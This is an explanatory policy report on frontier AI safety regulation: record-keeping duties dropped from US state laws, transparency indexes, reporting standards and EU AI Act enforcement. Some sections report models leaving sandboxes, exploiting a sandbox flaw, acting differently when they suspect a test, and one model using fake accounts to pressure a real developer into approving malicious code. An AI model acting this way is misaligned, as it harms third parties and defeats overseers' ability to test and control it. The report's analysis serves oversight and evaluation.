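The statement includes specific facts, such as the release date and the number of assessments that involved outsiders, but no measurements of risk. "Within our limits" refers to a requirement that the model could pass or fail, but readers would have to find the limits in the company's framework. The company may have defined them in words such as "significant help to a novice", and two careful people could apply that limit to the same test results and disagree.

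Neither law requires the company to keep the results. The five-year rule doesn't apply because the report contains no redactions. Outsiders who ask Heron 2 about nerve agents would be testing the released product with its safeguards on, perhaps after several updates. To repeat the company's test, they would need its questions, settings and scoring rules, which the company doesn't have to publish or file with either state.

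Anyone could notice a missing report, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the statement "within our limits" were false, the attorney general would have to obtain the company's records, show that the statement was materially false and overcome any defence that the company had acted reasonably and in good faith. A wrong release date would be much easier to prove, but the ban on false statements would not cover it, because the ban applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and the framework.

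If a company published the count of 9 in 1,200, a whistleblower or an official with the logs could more easily prove the company wrong. The laws offer no advantage for that extra precision, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the number out.

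## Why did American lawmakers drop the duty to keep repeatable test records?

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required developers to keep the test results supporting a statement such as "within our limits". New York removed that duty when it amended the Act in March 2026. Hochul had complained that the original was not specific enough, and technology companies had lobbied against it. But neither the governor nor the legislature seems to have explained publicly why the duty was removed.

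### The clause and its replacement

Section 1421(1)(d) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (bill S6953-B, 2025) required developers to record the specific tests and results they used to assess a frontier model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep this information for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. A company that released a model in February 2027 and withdrew it in August 2029 would have had to keep its test records until August 2034.

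Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original bill, introduced the amending bill, S8828, on 8 January (New York State Senate, 2026). It repealed and replaced the whole article.

| | Signed in December 2025 (S6953-B) | Signed in March 2026 (S8828) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and results | Keep enough detail for others to replicate the procedure, for the period of deployment plus five years | No duty |
| Safety plan | Keep an unredacted copy and dated revisions for the same period | Keep only redacted information, for five years |
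| State access to the full plan | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No express right |
| Internal use of a model | Counts as deployment | Does not count as deployment, but developers send summaries of any risk assessment |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Public report on each new model | None | Transparency report |

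The new text added some duties, including the transparency report, but removed the only one that covered the evidence a developer would use to write that report. The original clause would also have applied to models that a laboratory used only internally, because "deploy" included using a model as well as offering it to others.

The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the date to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the duty to keep test records was in force for those eight days.

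### What the clause would have kept for one test

In the earlier nerve agent test, two chemists found usable help in 9 of 1,200 answers, and the developer's limit was 12. A record that let someone else run the test again would need roughly these entries:

| Item | Entry | Why a second tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.1, with a checksum of its files | The developer may have updated the model since |
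| Prompts | All 400 requests, and the system prompt | Easier or harder requests would change the count |
| Tools | Web search switched off | Search could supply steps the model does not know |
| Settings | How randomly the model picks words, and the maximum length of an answer | A short limit could cut off the dangerous part |
| Number of runs | Three per request | A single run would miss some rare failures |
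| Scoring rules | An answer counts only if both chemists judge it usable | A different rule gives a different count |
| Raw outputs | The 1,200 answers, with each chemist's marks | Without them, nobody can recheck the original count |

The scoring rule could decide whether the model passes. Suppose both chemists marked the same 9 answers as usable, and one of them marked another 8. The model passes with a count of 9 if both chemists have to agree, but fails with a count of 17 if one is enough. A second tester who didn't know the rule could get 17 from the same answers and wrongly accuse the developer of lying.

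The raw outputs show which requests led to failures. Nine usable answers might come from nine different requests, or from three requests that each produced one every time. In the second case, the developer may have a narrow fault it can fix.

The clause may not have required developers to keep raw outputs. A company could have argued that "9 of 1,200" was the test result, and that nobody needs the old answers to run the test again. An official could have replied that a total alone isn't enough detail about the results. The clause also applied only "as and when reasonably possible", which gave companies another argument for keeping less.

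Even a complete record would have had limited use to outsiders. The clause mentioned "third parties" only to set the level of detail, and it gave them no access to the records. State officials could request the safety plan, but the Act gave them no similar right to the test records. The Act also set no pass mark, so the developer would still have chosen the limit of 12, and it could have kept perfect records of a poor test. Because the clause covered only information about tests, it didn't require anyone to keep the model itself. Once a company deleted the weights of version 3.1, nobody could have repeated the test on that model.

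The original Act banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions in any document the section required, with a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. The ban would probably have covered an altered test log.

### The clause began in California

New York's clause came almost word for word from SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that both houses passed in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, then keep the tests and results for as long as the model was available plus five years. New York's clause was slightly broader because it also covered any tests that the developer's own safety plan required.

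SB 1047 included other checks to support the record. The safety plan had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them. Each year a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance and list the materials they had reviewed. From January 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked compliance every year, and the lead auditor would have signed the report. This was much closer to the Navy's system, in which one person signs for the work and another inspects the evidence.

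Under SB 1047, auditors could have seen the test records, and the attorney general could have requested the safety plan and the full audit report. The public would have received only redacted versions of those two documents. The blogger thezvi therefore overstated public access in *Guide to SB 1047* by writing that "we" would get to examine and replicate the safety test results.

The audit duty grew as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, included a system for accrediting third parties to certify developers. In June 2024 a California State Assembly committee proposed mandatory audits from 2028, and the final bill moved the start forward to 2026.

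Opponents argued that compliance costs would hurt the industry, especially start-ups, and that fear of liability would discourage open-source releases (CalMatters, 2024). Wiener replied that the bill only required the safety testing companies had already agreed to do. In the IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, the lawyer Lily Li recalled concerns that the audit requirements were too stringent.

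Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main complaint was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The long extracts from his veto message quoted in later legislative papers contain no objection to keeping test records.

### Audits came and went in both states

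Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did not restore the duty to keep repeatable test records. The 8 July 2025 version required developers to describe to what extent outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. A company could have met this requirement by stating that nobody could reproduce its assessments, but readers would still have learned that the results could not be checked that way.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set out amendments that would add annual audits. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to check, with access to any material they reasonably needed. The committee argued that relying on companies to assess themselves would be like letting students grade their own exams. But it accepted that there were too few qualified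 AI auditors, so the audit requirement would not have started until 2030.

By September, legislators had removed both the audits and the description of reproducibility from the bill. In its analysis of the new version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had dropped the audits "to address opposition concerns", but it did not specify which concerns. The industry letters it printed don't show which ones either, because the July letters responded to a version without audits, and the September letter responded to one from which legislators had already removed them.

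There is more evidence about why lawmakers dropped the description of reproducibility. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to making developers describe tests, safeguards and reproducibility "in detail". They argued that reproducibility may depend on the model, and that a detailed published plan could tie a developer to outdated methods. They also compared publishing security details to a bank posting the positions of its cameras online. The September analysis lists simpler disclosure requirements among the concessions to opponents, which probably explains the change.

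In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, originally wanted a third party to review each developer's safety plan. The bill as introduced required annual audits, but an amendment removed them before the legislature passed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The same round-up reports that whistleblower protections were removed because Bores's office believed existing labour law already covered most of them, but it gives no reason for removing the audits.

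The text of S6953-B does not require audits, although some law firm notes state that the Act signed in December did. The confusion may come from the bill's several versions. The California committee's July analysis also described the RAISE Act as requiring audits, but it cited version A. The New York Senate had printed version B on 9 June, six days after version A, and passed it on 12 June, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

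New York therefore passed SB 1047's record clause without the auditors who would have used the records. This made the clause easier to remove, because only the ban on deploying dangerous models depended on it, and only indirectly. Test records would have been obvious evidence in a dispute over whether a risk was unreasonable. After lawmakers removed the ban as well, the state had less need for the records, although they would still have helped to show whether a developer had followed its own framework.

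### The reasons on record

Hochul's memorandum on signing the Act in December comes closest to an official explanation. In it, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note from the law firm DWT. The passage DWT quotes does not mention test records.

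The criticism is partly fair, because the Act never defined "sufficient detail", and a specialist laboratory needs far less explanation than a general software tester. But instead of removing the duty, legislators could have listed the required items, as in the list for the nerve agent test, or left the details to the new state office's rules.

Hochul also wanted New York's law to match California's. MultiState reports that she had threatened to replace the bill with California's text or veto it. The compromise was a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass a second one changing it. Matching laws save companies from preparing two sets of documents. But the negotiators kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which California doesn't have, so they were willing to depart from California's text on points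 that mattered enough to them. The amendment's own findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and give no reason for dropping the duty to keep test records.

On the day Hochul signed the Act, Gounardes's office called it a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The statement does not identify the clauses the companies opposed. In California, where more of their arguments are on record, they complained mainly about the burden of paperwork and the risk of exposing secrets. The lobby group Chamber of Progress objected that SB 53 demanded "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation", and said that even describing a redaction could reveal business strategy.

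Supporters of SB 53 answered that large developers already did most of this work. State Senator Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law and have developers compete under the same rules. Anthropic also supported the bill, and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

Neither of the industry's objections is very strong against the New York clause. Storage costs almost nothing. 1,200 answers of 500 words each take up about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. Even 1,000 long transcripts of AI agents at work, at 5 megabytes each, would fit on a cheap memory stick. Staff would need time to write down settings and scoring rules, but a careful team has to do that anyway to compare one version of a model with the next.

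Secrecy is an even weaker objection, because the clause didn't require developers to publish the records or send them to the state. A better argument is that the records would be dangerous. A file containing nine usable answers about nerve agents would be worth stealing, and the clause would have required companies to protect it for years. Companies may also have feared that the records would be used against them in court. Either concern could justify strict rules on storage and access, but legislators do not seem to have considered such rules before removing the duty.

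Since then, lawmakers have shown more interest in outside reviewers than in test records. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A later bill in the New York State Senate covers third-party verifiers, who would not be allowed a financial stake in the developer. The developer would keep the verifier's report for at least five years and let the state inspect an unredacted copy, and the verifier would publish a summary. But a verifier can check a test a year later only if the developer still has the prompts, settings and answers.

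## What do the published documents show, and what do they leave out?

Neither California nor New York requires developers to keep repeatable test records, so the public has to judge models by what companies choose to publish. Some companies publish a great deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 80 pages long, although a single paragraph like the one about Heron 2 would arguably meet either state's requirements for a transparency report. Several groups have tried to measure these differences by scoring companies on what they disclose.

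### Two indexes and what they count

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it after release. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release.

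The 2025 edition changed some of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so a harder test and a different group of companies could explain part of the fall from 58 to about 41. The same companies did not necessarily become more secretive.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those with consumer products, perhaps because business customers such as banks can refuse to buy a model until they get answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The index suggests that they want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. Companies also scored considerably higher if they wrote their own transparency reports for the researchers, so the score partly measures how much staff time a company spent on the index.

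A high transparency score does not reliably show that a company has met a particular legal duty. IBM and Writer, which makes AI tools for businesses, were among the more transparent companies in the 2025 index, yet the AIAL researchers list both as having no training data summary.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses how responsibly companies behave as well as what they disclose. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents, benchmark results and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven specialists then graded each company in each area, using their own weightings of the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

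| Company | Overall grade and score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
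| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Every company's grade for sharing information was at least as high as its grade for assessing risk. But the information-sharing grade covers more than disclosure. Five of its ten indicators concern voluntary commitments, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that publishes excellent test reports but disagrees with that statement could lose marks.

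The reviewers' comments are more informative than the grades. They found that companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. A framework could cover all ten subjects in the American laws and still have any of these faults.

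Mistral came last in the index, and the institute urged it to publish a full safety framework. As a signatory of the EU code, Mistral may have sent the AI Office confidential documents that it did not publish, but the reviewers could only give credit for what they could see.

Individual grades are also confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers agreed. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything.

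Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the AI field, similarly found that almost all leading developers report how their models do on tests of ability, but that their reporting on responsible AI tests, such as safety tests, is patchy.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 itself instead of the documents that companies publish under it. It rates the law against ten principles on a scale from 0 to 3, and no principle scores above 2 ("partial"). Transparency gets a 2, accountability gets a 1 because there is no independent audit, and the handling of training data gets a 0. The 0 is a little unfair to California, which regulates training data in a separate law. The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". That reasonably describes a framework, but large developers'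 transparency reports must also summarise the results of risk assessments.

A disclosure checklist gives credit for reporting a figure, whether or not the figure is true. A company that reported 9 × 10^24 training operations would get the same credit if the real figure were twice as high. The AI Safety Index goes somewhat further because it includes benchmarks that other organisations designed, such as Stanford's HELM Safety. But its reviewers depend heavily on companies' own model cards and survey answers for information about tests of dangerous capabilities.

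### What a well-reported test contains

An index can record that a company published its biological test results without showing whether a biologist could learn anything from them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, because many reports gave too little information for outsiders to judge the quality of a test. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and comes with examples of good reporting. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

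Applied to the earlier nerve agent test, the six categories would require roughly this:

| Category | What the report would explain |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Who might misuse the model, which steps in making the agent the requests cover, and what result would cause concern |
| Construction and scoring | How many requests there were, what one looked like, who the chemists were and how often they disagreed |
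| Elicitation | Which version staff tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had and how hard they tried to get good answers |
| Model performance | The count of 9 in 1,200, with a range of uncertainty |
| Baseline | How well people did on the same requests without the model |
| Interpretation | What the company concluded and what result would have changed its mind |

The nerve agent report had no baseline, so it doesn't show how much the nine usable answers add to the danger. They might add little if a student could find the same steps in a library in an hour, but they would matter much more if trained chemists had failed to find those steps in a week.

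It also gave no range of uncertainty. If the answers are independent, a count of 9 in 1,200 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The model passed because the company's limit was 12 answers, or 1%, but the test could not rule out a true rate above that limit.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the other two left out. All three were weak at providing examples of test material and at fully describing the conditions under which staff had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

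Those omissions are serious because a biologist can't tell whether a test is too easy without seeing an example question, and nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a lack of effort in testing it without knowing the testing conditions. But the sample was only three reports on one kind of risk, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed and before any of the American laws took effect.

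A dishonest company could meet all 28 criteria with invented results, but it would have to invent many more details and keep them consistent.

### One figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The system card includes tests of whether the model stays inside its sandbox.

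In tests where Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials (such as passwords and access keys) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3% of scenarios, and Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

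The 3.1% is a specific measurement, so it does well on the first of the five questions from the submarine comparison. Its precision depends on the number of scenarios, which a percentage doesn't reveal:

| Scenarios tested | Scenarios in which the model went outside | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 2.1% to 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 310 | 2.8% to 3.5% |

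With 100 scenarios for each model, a drop from 39 to 3 would almost certainly not be chance. Readers should treat Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as tied, because Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent. If staff made 1,000 scenarios by slightly rewording 50, the results would be less certain than they appear in the table.

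The meaning of "3.1% of scenarios" depends on how staff counted repeated attempts. If they ran each scenario once, a model with this rate would have a 27% chance of going outside at least once in ten similar tasks (1 − 0.969^10). If they ran each scenario ten times and counted the scenario if any attempt went outside, the rate would be about 0.3% per attempt.

The second question is whether the model could have failed. A rate of 3.1% is clearly better than 39%, but neither number establishes how low the rate has to be before release. The biology results in the same card raise a similar problem. Anthropic had people use the model on two difficult research tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Each task had 16 participants, and 13 in the virus task and 14 in the metals task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No team's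 report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that these results did not cross its second threshold for biological risk. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he objected that readers needed to know what higher number would have crossed it. Anthropic published the measurements, but readers could not reproduce its judgement from them.

Neither the American laws nor the EU code, which Anthropic has signed, specifies how long the sandbox test transcripts must be kept. The AI Office can at least ask for samples.

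The public has much less to work with:

| What a reader might want to know | Can the reader check it? |
|---|---|
| Did Anthropic change the figure after publishing it? | Yes, by saving a copy of the card |
| Does the released model leave a sandbox that the reader has built? | Partly; anyone can test Fable, but Anthropic decides who gets Mythos |
| Did staff score each scenario correctly? | No, that takes the transcripts |
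| Did Mythos 5 face the same scenarios with the same tools? | No, that takes the test files and settings |
| Did staff leave out any runs? | No, that takes a complete log |
| Would the rate be the same in ordinary use? | No, even the complete records might not settle this |

Press coverage repeated Anthropic's measurement and did not add a second one. Pogorelec's headline refers to "less sandbox-breaking behavior", and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise attributes the improvement to Anthropic's own controlled tests.

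On the fifth question, publishing a false figure could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because the law's definition of that risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Proving a violation would require the same transcripts that readers can't see.

Other figures from the same release are easier to check. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Because the number of cases is given and the flaws were already public, a security firm with access to the model could build a similar test. An engineer at Mozilla also said the model had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla can check against its own bug records. Anthropic also relayed praise from a security firm, but readers cannot confirm it because Anthropic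 did not name the firm.

Companies do publish unflattering results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The same card described the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. A company has little reason to invent findings like these, so they are more believable than praise. But Anthropic rated the sandbox incident "low severity", and readers can't judge that rating without knowing which files the model read.

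### When a model suspects that it is being tested

A language model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, because the test is part of the text it responds to, and signs of a test can change what it does next. If so, even accurate records of every action during the test could give a misleading picture of how the model usually behaves.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

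*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts from an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

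A model can consider that it is in a test without acting differently, so the 96% and 43% figures are compatible. The 43% is arguably more worrying because it concerns behaviour. But as cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters for the sandbox result. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all its failures must come from the remaining runs. Their failure rate would be

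3.1% / (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. If *s* were 43%, the rate in the other runs would be 5.4%, which is not much worse than the published figure. At 96%, it would be 77.5%.

The same reasoning applies to the improvement over Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 never went outside the sandbox in scenarios it recognised as tests, but did so in 39% of the others, the same as Mythos 5's overall rate, it would score 3.1% by recognising 92% of the scenarios. The whole improvement could therefore come from recognising tests, with no change in how the model behaves when it does not recognise one.

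That is a worst case, not an estimate. The 96% and 43% come from different tests, Mythos 5 may also have recognised some scenarios, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly when it suspects a test. But the sandbox figure alone cannot rule out this explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because of awareness of testing.

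Their disagreement followed an incident in July 2026, when UK AISI was measuring Mythos 5's hacking ability. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, into approving malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model's written reasoning often described its targets as simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where its answer to a direct question was that an attack would harm real people. The researchers also found similar results in models from other companies.

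Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A developer cannot dismiss a failure on the grounds that the model thought nobody was real, because in July the model attacked a real person. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test. The 3.1% figure is therefore better evidence that Mythos 5.2 still sometimes leaves its sandbox than that it would rarely do so in ordinary use.

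Developers could make such results more informative by reporting failure rates separately for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. They could also run more and less realistic versions of the same task and publish the difference. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes. The report still describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", which readers can't convert into a number.

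Records from ordinary use avoid some of this difficulty. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs that Anthropic monitored. But 0.01% of 100 million outputs would be 10,000, so readers need the total as well as the rate. They also need to know how much the monitors miss. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

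### What developers have good reason to withhold

Developers have some strong arguments for leaving details out. Publishing the nerve agent requests and the nine usable answers would help people who want to make nerve agents. A full transcript of a sandbox escape could expose a flaw that other companies haven't fixed. Details of how staff monitor a model could help thieves, or the model itself, avoid detection.

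Companies have another reason to withhold test scenarios, even harmless ones. Published scenarios may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise them as tests. Publishing a test makes it easier to repeat but may make its results less reliable.

Concern about trade secrets is partly justified, because a competitor could learn something valuable from the sources and proportions of a model's training data. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and may have less to lose.

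These arguments justify keeping prompts, answers and some methods secret, but they don't justify much of what a typical report leaves out. An attacker gains nothing from reading "31 of 1,000 scenarios" instead of "3.1%". It also wouldn't help an attacker to know how many times staff ran each scenario, how they counted a failure, or whether they ran the same test on an older model. A company can also publish a harmless question in the same format as a dangerous one, so that outside experts can see what kind of test it was.

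Keeping details from the public also doesn't justify keeping them from a trusted reader. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its risk report, but METR, its outside reviewer, could see them.

For material that has to stay secret, a developer could publish a checksum, a short code computed from the complete test file, on the day it releases the model. The code would reveal nothing about the file's contents. An official or auditor who later obtained the file could compute the code again and confirm that nobody had altered the prompts, answers or scores since release. They would still have to read the transcripts to find out whether the scores were right.

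## What can regulators demand, and what have they demanded so far?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal right to demand the test answers behind a published figure, along with powers to test models itself, require changes and impose fines. By early December it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies but had not publicly used the other powers. California and New York did not give the offices that receive developers' reports an express right to inspect test records, so those states depend on their attorneys general and on general investigative powers.

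### Asking for documents

*Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to request the documents that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, along with any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The additional information matters more as evidence, because the EU's documentation form leaves out the training logs and a Model Report needs only five samples from each evaluation. The Commission can request the logs, or every answer in a test, if it needs them to check compliance.

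Each request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

Suppose the developer in the nerve agent example reports usable help in 9 of 1,200 answers. An official could ask for all 1,200 answers and the chemists' marks. If the marks showed 26 usable answers, the developer would have to explain the false figure. If the developer had deleted the answers, the official could not obtain them but could still ask who deleted them and when.

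On its AI Act help site, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers when these are not enough. Dialogues are quicker, and engineers may speak more freely in them. But the Act ties its fines for misleading information to formal requests, so a company probably risks less by giving a vague answer in a meeting than by giving the same answer in a formal reply.

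Officials can also learn from other people what to request. When enforcement began, the AI Office opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build on other providers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who knew that the 1,200 answers existed could tell the office which file to request.

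### Testing the model directly

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of EU government representatives. It can do so when the information it has requested is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

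The article mentions access through an API, the connection that software uses to send requests to a model, and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a provider cannot grant access but make the model too slow to test.

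The provider may have to switch off any logging of what the Commission's testers do. Otherwise it could read their questions, which might end up in a later model's training data. Experts with access to the weights could also use tools to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a possible test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2.

These tests would provide evidence from someone other than the developer, but they wouldn't replace the developer's records. If the AI Office repeated the nerve agent test on version 3.1 and counted 14 usable answers, it still wouldn't know whether the developer's staff had also counted 14 the first time but written down 9. To find out, the office would need the original answers and marks.

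The Commission may struggle to find independent testers. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own small staff. It also cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

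The Commission can inspect the offices of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give it no similar right to search a model provider's premises. The Commission depends on the provider to find the relevant files and hand them over.

### Requiring changes, withdrawal or recall

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure. It can tell a provider to comply with its documentation duties or, if based outside the EU, to appoint a representative there. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores one of these requests can be fined.

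A provider of a model with systemic risk can instead offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission may make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For instance, a provider could promise to keep all test transcripts for ten years, which the code of practice does not require. The Commission could reopen proceedings if the provider broke the promise.

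The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it completes a full investigation. It can do this if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A recall works best for models that people use over the internet, because the provider can switch off the service. The electronics company in Seoul from the earlier example let anyone in Europe download its model. The Commission could make the company take the files down, but the company cannot delete the copies people already have.

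### How large a fine can be

*Article 101* limits fines to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can then impose a fine for any of four things:

- breaching the Act's rules
- failing to answer a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
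- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for withholding information or access, but the consolidated text has the same limit for all four.

The Commission would not have to prove that a company lied, because negligence is enough. In the earlier example, where a software fault hid 40 answers from the chemists, the company's report to the AI Office could be incomplete even though everyone who signed it believed it.

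The American penalties are much smaller. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes. For companies of three sizes, the limits compare as follows:

| Annual revenue, in euros or dollars | Maximum EU fine | Maximum for a first violation in California or New York |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | €15 million | None, because penalties apply only to large developers |
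| 1 billion | €30 million | $1 million |
| 40 billion | €1.2 billion | $1 million |

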